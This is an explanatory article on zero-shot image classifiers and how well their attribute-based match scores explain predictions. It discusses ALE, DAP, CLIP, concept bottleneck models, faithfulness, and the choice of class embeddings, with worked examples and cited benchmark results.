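# Explaining image classifiers by matching image features to class embeddings

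## Classifying an image by matching it to a description of the class

A person who has read that a zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes can recognise one without having seen one before. Zero-shot learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to build image classifiers with the same ability. An ordinary classifier learns every class from labelled photographs, but a zero-shot classifier has photographs of only some classes. It also has a description of every class, and it must recognise the remaining classes from their descriptions alone.

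The description may also explain the classifier's choice. If a classifier chose "zebra" because the image matched a description containing "striped" and "has hooves", those words look like reasons for the choice, and producing them takes no extra work. Whether they are the actual reasons depends on how the classifier computes the match, and on whether its score for "has hooves" is related to hooves at all.

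### Seen and unseen classes

A class is called seen if it has training images and unseen if it has none. The two groups have to be connected, and the classic set-up does this with a table of attributes, which are named properties that several classes can share, such as "has stripes". Each class has one row in the table. This row is the class embedding, a vector that describes the class and comes from a source other than the images.

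Research in this area often uses two image collections with such tables. Animals with Attributes (AWA) covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, usually with 40 seen classes and 10 unseen. The photographs in the first version were not free to distribute, so *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AWA2, which has 37,322 freely licensed images of the same animals. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes for things like beak shape and wing colour. It is harder than AWA because its classes differ in small details. The usual split keeps 50 species unseen. CUB's annotators labelled each photograph individually, and the collection also includes the positions of 15 body parts, so researchers can check whether a method that reports a red wing was responding to the wing.

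Zero-shot methods usually take their image features from a network already trained on 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Xian and colleagues noticed that these 1,000 included six of the ten AWA classes treated as unseen, among them the giant panda and the leopard. They made a new split whose unseen classes are all outside the 1,000. On AWA2, the accuracy of ALE, a method that matches image features to attribute vectors, was 80.3% on the old split and 62.5% on the new one.

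Even the clean test is easier than real use, because the classifier chooses among only the ten unseen classes. In practice, a photograph could show an animal from a seen or an unseen class, so the generalized zero-shot test includes all classes as possible answers. On this test, ALE's accuracy on the unseen classes dropped from 62.5% to 14.0%, because it assigned most of their images to the 40 seen classes. Its accuracy on the seen classes was 81.8%.

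To get one number out of two, researchers report the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum:

2 × 81.8 × 14.0 / (81.8 + 14.0) = 23.9

The ordinary average would be 47.9, a respectable mark for a classifier that fails at the part of the job that matters here. An older attribute method in the same comparison scored 84.7% on seen classes and 0.0% on unseen ones. Its average is above 42 and its harmonic mean is zero. (All these are results from 2017 and belong to the history of the field.)

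### The last layer of a network as a match

To see what a class embedding changes, it helps to look at how an ordinary network reaches its decision. All layers except the last turn an image x into a vector of numbers h(x), the image features. The last layer holds one vector w_y for each class y and computes

score(y) = w_y · h(x)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Many networks also add a constant for each class, which doesn't affect the argument. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. So an ordinary classifier already matches image features to class vectors, and many papers call the match score "compatibility".

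Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, state this reading as a small theorem about convolutional networks, the standard design for images. In these networks, h(x) is an average over positions in the image. The dot product of w_y with an average equals the average of the dot products, so computing the class score this way is equivalent to comparing every position with w_y and averaging the results. Formally, the network is therefore a model that explains itself by comparing images to one prototype per class.

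In practice the explanation is uninformative, because nobody knows what the individual entries of a class vector stand for. If entry 317 is large in both the horse vector and the features of a photograph, it helps the horse class win, but training set that entry of the horse vector to whatever value separated the classes best. The class vector also doesn't closely match the images in its class. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine similarity between class vectors and the features of the images in each class, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It averaged about 0.5 on three datasets. When they replaced each learned vector on CUB with five cluster centres of the class's own features, the similarity rose to 0.87 and accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 78.6%. The centres represent the class better, but the meaning of their entries is still unknown.

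Zero-shot learning must replace w_y for a different reason. It has no photographs of zebras from which to learn a zebra vector, so it computes the vector from the description. With attributes, the method uses the seen classes to learn how to translate the table's columns into image features. The match score is then a sum with one term per attribute, and each term is that attribute's contribution. A reader can look up how much "has stripes" added to the zebra's score, and that number is part of the calculation that produced the prediction. Most other explanations come from a second procedure that runs after the decision and is meant to reconstruct it.

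### CLIP and concept bottleneck models

Attribute tables take a lot of work to fill in, and they limit a classifier to the properties that someone thought of. CLIP instead takes its class vectors from ordinary language. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. They used 400 million captioned images from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, this contrastive training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it between the image and all the other captions.

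CLIP can classify a photograph given only the names of the classes. The user puts each name into a phrase such as "A photo of a zebra", the text network turns the phrase into a vector, and CLIP picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. Radford and colleagues point out that the text network in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier, so w_y in the earlier equation is now the vector for the phrase naming class y. In 2021, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all of them.

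Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" more broadly than Xian and colleagues do. The dataset is new to CLIP, but the classes need not be, and the 400 million captioned web images it was trained on almost certainly include many zebras. CLIP's class vectors are also hard to interpret. The vector for "zebra" is computed from words, but its entries don't correspond to named attributes, so no single entry stands for stripes. Explaining CLIP's classifications therefore requires some additional way to connect them to named attributes.

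In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a concept bottleneck model as f(g(x)), where g predicts a set of concepts from the image x and f computes the answer from those predictions alone. A concept is any named property or phrase used as a unit of explanation, so attributes are one kind. For knee X-rays, they used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can change that value and see how the prediction changes. For birds, they used 112 of CUB's attributes, and their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. The answer may still depend on more than the named concepts, because the predicted concept scores can carry other information about the class, a problem known as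 leakage.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Researchers often conflate the two, but an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and its reader would have no way to notice. The paper is about language systems, but the same distinction applies to images.

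A classifier can label images correctly by relying on something other than the object it names. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an older type of image classifier, not a deep network, that did very well on a standard benchmark. They computed which pixels its decisions depended on. For some horse pictures, these pixels were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

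If this classifier came with a list of reasons such as hooves, a mane and a rider, anyone would accept it, since all three are in the picture. But the list would be wrong, because the classifier actually relied on the source tag in the lower left, absurd as that sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. They give the example of a judge who relies on one when a system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

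Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, because people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also treat the label "inherently interpretable", given to some models because of their design, as a claim that needs testing. The same applies to match scores. The contributions add up exactly to the score, and that part needs no test, but a source tag in the corner could raise the number under "has hooves" just as it raised the score for "horse". To find out, one has to change the image, for instance by covering the hooves, and see whether the number falls. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test, and they argue for grading faithfulness by degree.

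### Three checks on explanatory power

Explanatory power here means how much of a prediction a reader can account for with a few named properties that the classifier detected correctly. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists twelve properties of a good explanation and recommends testing them independently. For match scores, most of the dispute is about three checks.

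Methods differ in the share of the score that comes from named properties. The share is 100% in a pure attribute match, where every term in the sum has a name, and zero when CLIP matches an image to a class name alone. Many methods fall in between. If zebra beats horse by 5 points and named properties account for 3 of them, the other 2 are unexplained. The share depends on how much each property contributes to the decision, which can differ a lot from how visible the property is. Hooves may be obvious in a photograph but do nothing to separate a zebra from a horse. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains a prediction by showing each concept's contribution to the final score instead of its raw strength.

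The next check is whether the properties are truly in the image, which the benchmarks make difficult. Koh and colleagues found CUB's annotations noisy and cleaned them by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these class-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of the image and concept pairs, and on about 84% when only the annotators' most certain annotations are counted. They often disagree because the bird's legs are hidden, or because its sex or plumage is in the minority for its species. Sometimes the annotator was wrong, as in one photograph that shows only a head, where the annotator also marked properties of the body and tail.

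That makes a very high concept accuracy suspicious. The models of Koh and colleagues got about 97% of the class-level labels right. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that relied on the evidence in each photograph would stay near 82%, and that anything far above that must come from recognising the species and filling in what such birds usually look like. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, so 82% is only a rough limit. Before the audit, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) had reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image.

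Descriptions with many properties are also harder for a reader to take in. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran studies with 125 participants. People recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when given 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when given 32, and most participants wanted no more than 32. Individuals varied widely. Even the short lists were only modestly useful, as people given 8 concepts guessed the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% when they saw example images instead.

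A full list of contributions has 85 entries on AWA and 312 on CUB, so it needs to be shortened, but the shortened list leaves out part of the score. In *VLG-CBM* (2024), Srivastava and colleagues proposed controlling the length with the number of effective concepts, which measures how many concepts a model uses for a prediction. They did this partly to make explanations easier to read and partly because of evidence they cite that, once the list is long enough, randomly picked concepts give nearly the same accuracy as carefully picked ones.

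## Attribute vectors and the sum of named contributions

In Attribute Label Embedding (ALE), which did badly on unseen animals in the generalized test, every term of the match score has a name. *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) proposed ALE as a replacement for Direct Attribute Prediction, which trains a separate detector for each attribute. A longer study, *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2015), also checked how well ALE's attribute scores detect the attributes. ALE was better than Direct Attribute Prediction at naming the class, but on one of the two datasets it was worse at detecting the attributes.

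### The score and its parts

ALE scores an image x against a class y by computing

F(x, y) = θ(x)′ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) holds the image features, and φ(y) is the class's row in the attribute table. The prime mark turns a column vector into a row. The matrix W has one row per image feature and one column per attribute, and zero-shot training changes only W. The product Wφ(y) replaces the learned class vector w_y of an ordinary network.

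Multiplying θ(x)′ by W first gives a vector with one number per attribute. Akata and colleagues read each column of W as a classifier for one attribute, and the resulting numbers as the image's attribute scores. The match score is then a sum:

F(x, y) = Σ_j [θ(x)′W]_j φ_j(y)

The j-th term, attribute j's contribution, multiplies the image's score for the attribute by the table's entry for that attribute and class.

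The image features in these experiments were Fisher vectors, which are computed without a deep network. Akata and colleagues computed hand-designed descriptors of local texture and colour on regular grids over each photograph, then summarised them in one vector of up to 65,536 numbers. For the 85 attributes of AWA, W therefore has up to about 5.6 million weights. The score for "has stripes" is a weighted sum of up to 65,536 unnamed numbers, so the reader can't tell from the explanation what in the photograph produced the score.

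Suppose a photograph has attribute scores of 2.0 for stripes, 1.5 for hooves and −0.5 for spots. With the attributes in that order, the class embeddings are (1, 1, 0) for zebra, (0, 1, 0) for horse and (0, 0, 1) for leopard. Zebra scores 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, horse scores 1.5 and leopard scores −0.5, so the classifier predicts zebra.

A contrastive explanation accounts for the choice of one class over another by subtracting their scores attribute by attribute. Stripes and hooves both raise the zebra's score, but hooves add the same 1.5 to the horse's score, so the zebra's lead of 2.0 over the horse comes from stripes alone. Its lead over the leopard is 4.0, with 2.0 from stripes, 1.5 from hooves and 0.5 from spots. Spots contribute to the lead because the leopard loses 0.5 for spots that the classifier didn't find.

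### What the coding of the table does to the reasons

The table can use values other than 0 for absent attributes. Akata and colleagues also tried −1 for absent and +1 for present, and they tried subtracting the average class vector from every class vector. These choices reflect different assumptions about what makes classes similar. With 0 and 1, sharing an attribute makes two classes more similar, but both lacking it does not. With −1 and +1, a shared absence counts as much as a shared presence. Subtracting the average gives more weight to unusual values, such as the absence of an attribute that nearly all classes have.

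The table below recodes the example's three class vectors with −1 and +1, then subtracts the average of the recoded vectors. W and the attribute scores stay fixed throughout. Each cell lists stripes, hooves and spots in that order.

| Coding | Zebra's contributions | Zebra's score | Horse's contributions | Horse's score | Zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 2.0, 0, 0 |
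| −1 and +1 | 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 4.0 | −2.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0 | 4.0, 0, 0 |
| −1 and +1, average subtracted | 2.67, 1.0, 0.33 | 4.0 | −1.33, 1.0, 0.33 | 0 | 4.0, 0, 0 |

The classifier predicts zebra in all three rows, but the reasons listed under zebra change. With −1 for absent and +1 for present, the absence of spots adds half a point as a reason. Subtracting the average then makes stripes more important and hooves less important, since two of the three classes have hooves. The contrastive explanation consists of stripes alone in every row. Its size doubles in the second row because present and absent are two units apart there instead of one.

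Both changes replace every class embedding φ(y) with cφ(y) + m, where c is a positive number and m is a vector shared by all classes. The score F(x, y) becomes cF(x, y) + θ(x)′Wm. The last term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when one class's score is subtracted from another's, and the recoding only multiplies the difference by c.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, prove the corresponding result for a wider family of classifiers, in which each input feature adds its own curve to each class's score. Adding the same curve to every class leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged. The paper illustrates this with six small models, each with three classes and one feature. In one model every curve rises, in another every curve falls, and in a third they oscillate, yet all six models make identical predictions. Someone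 looking at any one of these plots would probably draw conclusions that contradict the model's predictions. The family includes multiclass linear models, and ALE's score is linear in the image features.

"Stripes contributed 2.0 to zebra" is hard to interpret on its own, because the number depends on the baseline someone chose when coding the table. A different baseline could have made it 2.67 without changing any predictions.

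Contrastive explanations avoid this problem, but each one covers only the two classes it compares. Zhang and colleagues also studied a model that sorts newborns into 12 outcomes, including survival. The usual plot shows each cause of death relative to survival, and nearly every risk seems to fall as birthweight rises. A medical expert asked why the causes didn't differ more. Zhang and colleagues then chose the baseline so that each curve rises where the average probability of its class rises. In the new plot, the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in accidents. The old plot correctly compared each cause with survival, but the expert wanted to know about each cause by itself.

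By default, ALE also rescales every class embedding to length 1, so that each class matches its own description better than any other. This adjustment does change the contrast. The zebra's vector (1, 1, 0) has length 1.41 and the horse's has length 1, so rescaling shrinks only the zebra's entries. In the example, stripes now favour zebra over horse by 1.41, while hooves count against zebra by 0.44, even though both animals have hooves. Rescaling can also change the prediction. If the stripes score were 0.5 instead of 2.0, the prediction would change from zebra (2.0 to 1.5) to horse (1.5 to 1.41).

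Akata and colleagues kept the rescaling because it improved accuracy. With the larger Fisher vectors, it raised accuracy on unseen classes from 44.9% to 48.5% on AWA and from 22.7% to 26.9% on CUB. These runs also used graded table entries instead of 0 and 1, such as the average vote of ten students on whether an animal has an attribute. Graded entries gave about four points higher accuracy on both datasets, but they make contributions a little harder to interpret. A small contribution can now mean that the image shows little of the attribute or that the class is only weakly associated with it.

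Newer methods go further in adjusting the table. *Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) doubles every entry above a threshold, then multiplies the whole table by a constant. The threshold and constant are both tuned to the model. If zebra has 0.9 for an attribute and horse has 0.4, doubling entries above 0.5 increases the difference from 0.5 to 1.4. In a score like ALE's, that would change the contrast for this attribute but not for others.

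### Training for the class

ALE learns W from photographs of the seen classes, each labelled only with its class. For a photograph whose correct class is y* and any wrong class y, it computes

ℓ(y) = 1 + F(x, y) − F(x, y*)

This is positive when the wrong class beats the correct one or comes within one point of it. Let r be the number of wrong classes for which that happens, and let β_r = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r. The photograph's penalty is

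(β_r / r) × Σ_y max{0, ℓ(y)}

and training lowers the average penalty over all photographs. The factor in front makes mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. If only one wrong class is too close, its ℓ counts in full, but if ten are too close, each counts for 0.29.

No part of this penalty checks whether the attribute scores are right. In each training step, ALE takes a photograph, draws wrong classes at random until it finds one that scores too high, and adds a multiple of

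θ(x) [φ(y*) − φ(y)]′

to W. Suppose the photograph shows a zebra and the wrong class is horse. With 0 and 1 as the codes, the difference between the class embeddings is (1, 0, 0), so the step changes only the stripes column of W. Whatever separates this photograph from horse photographs will go into that column. If the zebras in the training set stand on dry grass and the horses stand in stables, dry grass will raise the stripes score.

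*Semantically Consistent Regularization for Zero-Shot Recognition* (Morgado and Vasconcelos, 2017) describes a more general gap. Training to predict the class constrains only the combinations of attribute scores that appear in the scores of seen classes. AWA has 40 seen classes and 85 attributes, so at least 45 directions in the space of attribute scores remain unconstrained. CUB has 150 seen classes and 312 attributes, so at least 162 directions do. In the small example, if only zebra and horse are seen, training never updates the spots column because both classes have 0 for spots, yet the leopard's score depends entirely on that column.

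The same gap affects attributes that always occur together. If the seen animals with hooves are exactly the ones that eat grass, training can determine the sum of the two attribute scores but not how to divide it between them. Scores of 1.5 for hooves and 0.5 for eating grass fit the training classes exactly as well as the reverse.

Such overlap is common in the real tables. Akata and colleagues compressed CUB's 312 attributes to 25 combined dimensions and got about the same accuracy with the larger Fisher vectors. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), which uses CLIP to score images on attributes, notes that correlation between the scores limits how independently people can interpret them.

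### Direct Attribute Prediction

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, introduced Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP) together with the AWA dataset. They took AWA's attribute table from an earlier study of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. DAP first trains one classifier per attribute, which estimates the probability that a photograph has it. It then multiplies the probabilities that fit each class's description:

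p(y | x) ∝ Π_j p(a_j = φ_j(y) | x)

For zebra, this means multiplying the probabilities of stripes, hooves and no spots. Multiplying them assumes that the attributes are independent, which they aren't.

DAP's product is closely related to ALE's sum. Akata and colleagues built their version of DAP from logistic classifiers, where the log-odds of attribute j are a weighted sum s_j of the image features. The logarithm of the product is then Σ_j φ_j(y) s_j plus a term that is the same for all classes. DAP therefore ranks the classes by a sum of named contributions, just as ALE does with the codes 0 and 1. If the example's attribute scores came from DAP, they would correspond to probabilities of 0.88 for stripes, 0.82 for hooves and 0.38 for spots. Zebra's lead of 2.0 over horse would still come entirely from stripes, and it would make zebra about 7.4 times as probable.

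The methods differ in how they learn the attribute columns. DAP trains each column to detect its attribute, while ALE trains all the columns together to rank the classes. Akata and colleagues compared the two methods on unseen classes, using the same image features for both. They measured attribute detection by AUC, the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

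| Method | Class accuracy, AWA | Class accuracy, CUB | Attribute AUC, AWA | Attribute AUC, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 41.0% | 12.3% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| ALE | 48.5% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 59.4% |

On AWA, ALE's class accuracy was 7.5 points higher than DAP's, and its attribute detection was no worse. On CUB, ALE more than doubled DAP's class accuracy, but its attribute AUC was 5.4 points lower. An AUC of 50% is chance, so DAP was 14.8 points above chance and ALE only 9.4, a loss of more than a third. This is an early measurement of a trade-off between predicting the class well and detecting the attributes correctly.

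Akata and colleagues acknowledge the drop but call ALE's AUC "still reasonable", and they conclude that ALE improves on DAP "without losing attribute interpretability". That conclusion fits their results on AWA but not on CUB. DAP's explanations on CUB would also be poor. Its AUC of 64.8% means that a bird without a red wing outscores a bird with one about a third of the time, and a full explanation adds up 312 contributions of roughly this quality.

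The comparison also mixes two changes, because ALE used graded, rescaled class embeddings while DAP used plain 0s and 1s. In the same study, ALE with plain codes reached 42.4% on AWA and 20.5% on CUB. By this rough accounting, training for the class explains only 1.4 of the 7.5 points gained on AWA and 8.2 of the 14.6 points gained on CUB, and the better class embeddings explain the rest. Training for the class therefore helped most on CUB, where the attribute scores also got worse. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but this result would be expected if the columns had learned to separate species using whatever image features helped.

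An average AUC also hides large differences between attributes. On AWA, ALE's AUC was above 90% for "lives in ocean" and "is quadrupedal", but below 50%, worse than guessing, for "hibernates" and "is weak". Hibernation isn't visible in a photograph, but its contribution is still added to the score. The "lives in ocean" score presumably depends on blue water, which works well for whales but would mislead anyone who took the score to describe the animal itself. *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) still treats noisy attributes as a problem for both accuracy and interpretability, and proposes removing them from the table before training.

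AWA assigns attribute labels to classes, not individual photographs, so a zebra standing in tall grass counts as having visible hooves when the grass hides them. Even a high AUC on AWA is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. CUB's annotators specified attributes for each image, a practice that *Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* calls impractical.

### What accuracy says about the names

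High accuracy on seen classes is no evidence that the stripes column of W detects stripes. With enough photographs, ALE can learn a W that matches images to class vectors whose entries mean nothing. Akata and colleagues showed this in an experiment they designed for another purpose. They trained on photographs of all the classes and compared attribute vectors with vectors of 2,500 random numbers. The random vectors reached 56.1% accuracy on AWA and 22.5% on CUB, while the attribute vectors reached 52.5% and 21.6%.

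Accuracy on unseen classes is better evidence, because a random vector for an unseen class would be useless. Attributes also beat word vectors and class hierarchies on that test. But this evidence is limited too, because on CUB, ALE recognised unseen birds far better than DAP while detecting their attributes less well.

Morgado and Vasconcelos offer a possible reason why a classifier can recognise an unseen class even if its individual attribute scores are off. They measured how far the descriptions of unseen classes lie from combinations of the descriptions of seen classes. The average distance was 0.12 for CUB, a dataset of bird species, and 0.31 for AWA, a dataset of animals. The description of a new bird species is mostly a combination of the descriptions of familiar ones, so a classifier that gets those combinations right can recognise the new species.

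The experiment with all classes also shows how using named vectors affects accuracy when photographs are plentiful. Separate classifiers for each class, with no descriptions, reached 52.3% on AWA and 26.6% on CUB. Fixed attribute vectors were no less accurate on AWA but five points less accurate on CUB. When ALE has photographs of every class, it can also adjust the class embeddings, with a penalty for moving them too far from the original table. The entry under "has stripes" is then partly learned, so a reader can no longer look up its meaning in the table.

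### From Fisher vectors to deep networks

Deep features soon made these accuracies obsolete. Xian and colleagues found that DAP's accuracy on SUN, a dataset of 717 kinds of scene, rose from 22.1% to 38.9% when deep features replaced hand-designed ones. ALE still outperformed DAP with the new features. *Towards Effective Deep Embedding for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) reports accuracies on CUB of 54.9% for ALE and 40.0% for DAP, both using features from the same network.

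Morgado and Vasconcelos trained the network itself in both ways, rather than using ready-made features. One version learned to predict each attribute, as DAP does. The other learned to predict the class, as ALE does, using a last layer whose weights were fixed to the class embeddings. With GoogLeNet, a standard network of the time, the class-trained version scored 76.3% on AWA, compared with 68.9% for the attribute-trained version, and 57.1% on CUB, compared with 37.5%.

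Morgado and Vasconcelos then combined the two, adding a penalty for wrong attribute predictions to the class-trained network and letting the last layer differ slightly from the class embeddings. Either change alone improved accuracy on unseen classes by up to three points over the fixed layer. The attribute penalty helped most on a dataset of plankton images, where the unseen classes were least like combinations of the seen ones. Supervising the attributes can therefore also help to recognise the class, and the trade-off on CUB does not always hold. But they compared the versions only by class accuracy, so we don't know how much the attribute scores improved.

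In *Classifier Crafting*, Cavazza (2021) returns to the fixed last layer with newer networks. He takes a network already trained on ImageNet, replaces the weights of its last layer with the class embeddings of the seen classes, and freezes them. He then trains the rest of the network on photographs of the seen classes until its features fit these weights. To recognise an unseen class, he adds its embedding to the last layer as another set of weights, without further training.

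The match score is f(x) · φ(y), where f(x) is the network's output just before the last layer. W is no longer needed because the network learns to produce one number per entry of the class embedding directly. If those entries are attributes, the score splits into named contributions, as in ALE. But the network is far more flexible than a single matrix, so it can have the leakage known from concept bottleneck models.

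Cavazza writes that the method gains interpretability "at no additional cost", meaning that he can apply Grad-CAM, an existing technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, without extra training or annotation. That is true, but Grad-CAM also works on ordinary convolutional networks, so it doesn't depend on the fixed class embeddings. It also doesn't show which attribute the network detected in the highlighted regions. The fixed layer does make another explanation possible, the list of contributions, but Cavazza doesn't include it in his evidence.

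The accuracy results don't show a free gain either. Cavazza compared the fixed class embeddings with a second version, whose last layer holds visual prototypes. For seen classes, a prototype is the average of the class's image features. For unseen classes, he estimates it from the class embedding. These are the accuracies on unseen classes, with FLO standing for a collection of flower photographs:

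| Last layer | AWA | CUB | SUN | FLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class embeddings | 71.7% | 79.7% | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| Visual prototypes | 76.8% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| Average of both networks' predictions | 78.5% | 81.2% | 69.3% | 77.5% |

The version with class embeddings scores lower on all four datasets, by 1.2 points on CUB and by 11 on the flowers dataset. Averaging the two networks gives the best results, but half of that average comes from prototypes whose entries have no names. These scores date from 2021, and only the gaps between the rows matter here.

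The networks in the table also differ from the one in the demonstration in their class embeddings. For the accuracy tests, Cavazza derived the embeddings from text, using word statistics for three datasets and a language network for the flowers. For the demonstration, he used AWA's hand-made attributes, removed them from the class embeddings one at a time, and compared the Grad-CAM maps. Removing "is black" changed the maps more than removing "is timid", which had very little effect. He takes this as a sign that the network's attention depends on visible attributes.

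That is a sensible first check, and it does test the effect of a change, but it covers only a few example images and can't show that the slot for "is black" responds to black fur. Cavazza doesn't report attribute accuracy, the measurement that revealed ALE's weakness on CUB. He notes in a footnote that his class embeddings describe what to expect of a class, and that not every photograph of a zebra shows four legs. Training ignores this difference. For a close-up of a zebra's head, a higher number in the slot for four legs still raises zebra's score relative to every class without four legs, so training encourages the network to indicate legs that are outside the picture.

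## Class embeddings from text and knowledge graphs

Attribute tables are slow to make, and a table made for birds can't be used for dogs, so many researchers have taken their class embeddings from existing sources, such as Wikipedia or large databases of general knowledge. The classifier matches images to these vectors in the same way as before. But the entries in most of these vectors have no names, so the list of contributions no longer contains words that could serve as reasons.

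### An exact sum that tells the reader nothing

Word2Vec learns word vectors from text. It adjusts the vectors until each word's vector predicts the surrounding words well, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Akata and colleagues trained it on the English Wikipedia and used the resulting class-name vectors in ALE's score, in place of the attribute vectors.

The score is still an exact sum of one term per entry. But the entries have no known meaning, as in the last layer of an ordinary network, so a reader who sees that entry 212 contributed 0.3 learns nothing about the photograph or about zebras.

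Closer study of the vectors may not turn up a name either, because nothing in the training ties a property to a particular entry. Word2Vec's training depends only on dot products between vectors, and these stay the same when all the vectors rotate together. Let R be any rotation. Replacing φ(y) with Rφ(y) and W with WR′ leaves every match score unchanged:

θ(x)′WR′Rφ(y) = θ(x)′Wφ(y)

Rotating the word vectors and the image vector together leaves the class scores unchanged but changes how much each entry contributes to them. Suppose the word vectors are (2, 1) for zebra and (1, 2) for horse, and a photograph's vector is (3, 1). Zebra scores 6 + 1 = 7 and horse scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the first entry contributes 3 to zebra's lead of 2 and the second contributes −1. After all three vectors are rotated 45 degrees clockwise, zebra scores 6 + 1 = 7 and horse scores 6 − 1 = 5, so the first entry contributes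 nothing to the lead and the second contributes all of it.

With attributes, subtracting one class's score from another's removed the arbitrary baseline. With text and knowledge-graph embeddings, even the difference between two classes' scores has no fixed breakdown, because the axes can be rotated. An attribute table could be rotated too, but in practice the column names, chosen before training, determine which axes to use.

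Akata and colleagues also tried a class hierarchy, whose entries do have names. They took it from WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "is a kind of". Each class has a 1 for every category it belongs to and a 0 for the rest, with 150 entries for AWA and 299 for CUB. A reader can understand "is an ungulate", but such categories may not distinguish closely related classes. Zebras and horses are both equines in WordNet, so they share every category above them and differ only in the entries for "zebra" and "horse" themselves. An explanation of why the classifier chose zebra over horse would therefore only restate the class names. If both classes were unseen, training would never adjust those two columns of W, and the choice would depend on their random starting values.

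### Which source gives the best accuracy

An earlier comparison of sources had used different classifiers for different sources, so it was unclear whether the source or the classifier made the difference. Akata and colleagues kept the image features and the training method fixed and changed only the class embedding. In the same year, Akata, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, made a similar comparison with features from a deep network. They added GloVe, which learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur together. Xian, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Embeddings for Zero-shot Classification*, list the deep-network results source by source. These are the accuracies on unseen classes from both comparisons:

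| Class embedding | Fisher vectors, AWA | Fisher vectors, CUB | Deep features, AWA | Deep features, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 48.5% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 50.1% |
| Hierarchy | 40.4% | 18.5% | 51.2% | 20.6% |
| Word2Vec | 32.5% | 16.8% | 51.2% | 28.4% |
| GloVe | – | – | 58.8% | 24.2% |

Attributes are the most accurate embedding in every column, and also the easiest to read. With deep features, they outperform the best word vectors by about 8 points on AWA and 22 on CUB. Wikipedia text seems to describe the differences between a whale and a leopard reasonably well, but the differences between sparrow species poorly.

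In the 2013 paper that introduced ALE, the hierarchy beat binary attributes (0 or 1) on AWA. Akata and colleagues explain the later reversal by their switch to graded values. That switch can't fully explain it, because binary attributes also beat the hierarchy in the later study once they were rescaled, 44.6% to 40.4%.

Combining sources raises accuracy further. With deep features, adding both kinds of word vector and the hierarchy to the attributes increased accuracy from 66.7% to 73.9% on AWA and from 50.1% to 51.7% on CUB. However, some of the contributions in the resulting explanation come from entries that have no names.

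### Why this does not settle the trade-off

Attributes are more readable than word vectors, but they also rely on more human work, so comparing the two doesn't show that readability has no drawbacks. People filled in the attribute tables animal by animal for AWA and photograph by photograph for CUB, while Word2Vec needed only a copy of Wikipedia. Akata and colleagues call Word2Vec's weaker results "not unexpected", since attributes and hierarchies rely on expert supervision.

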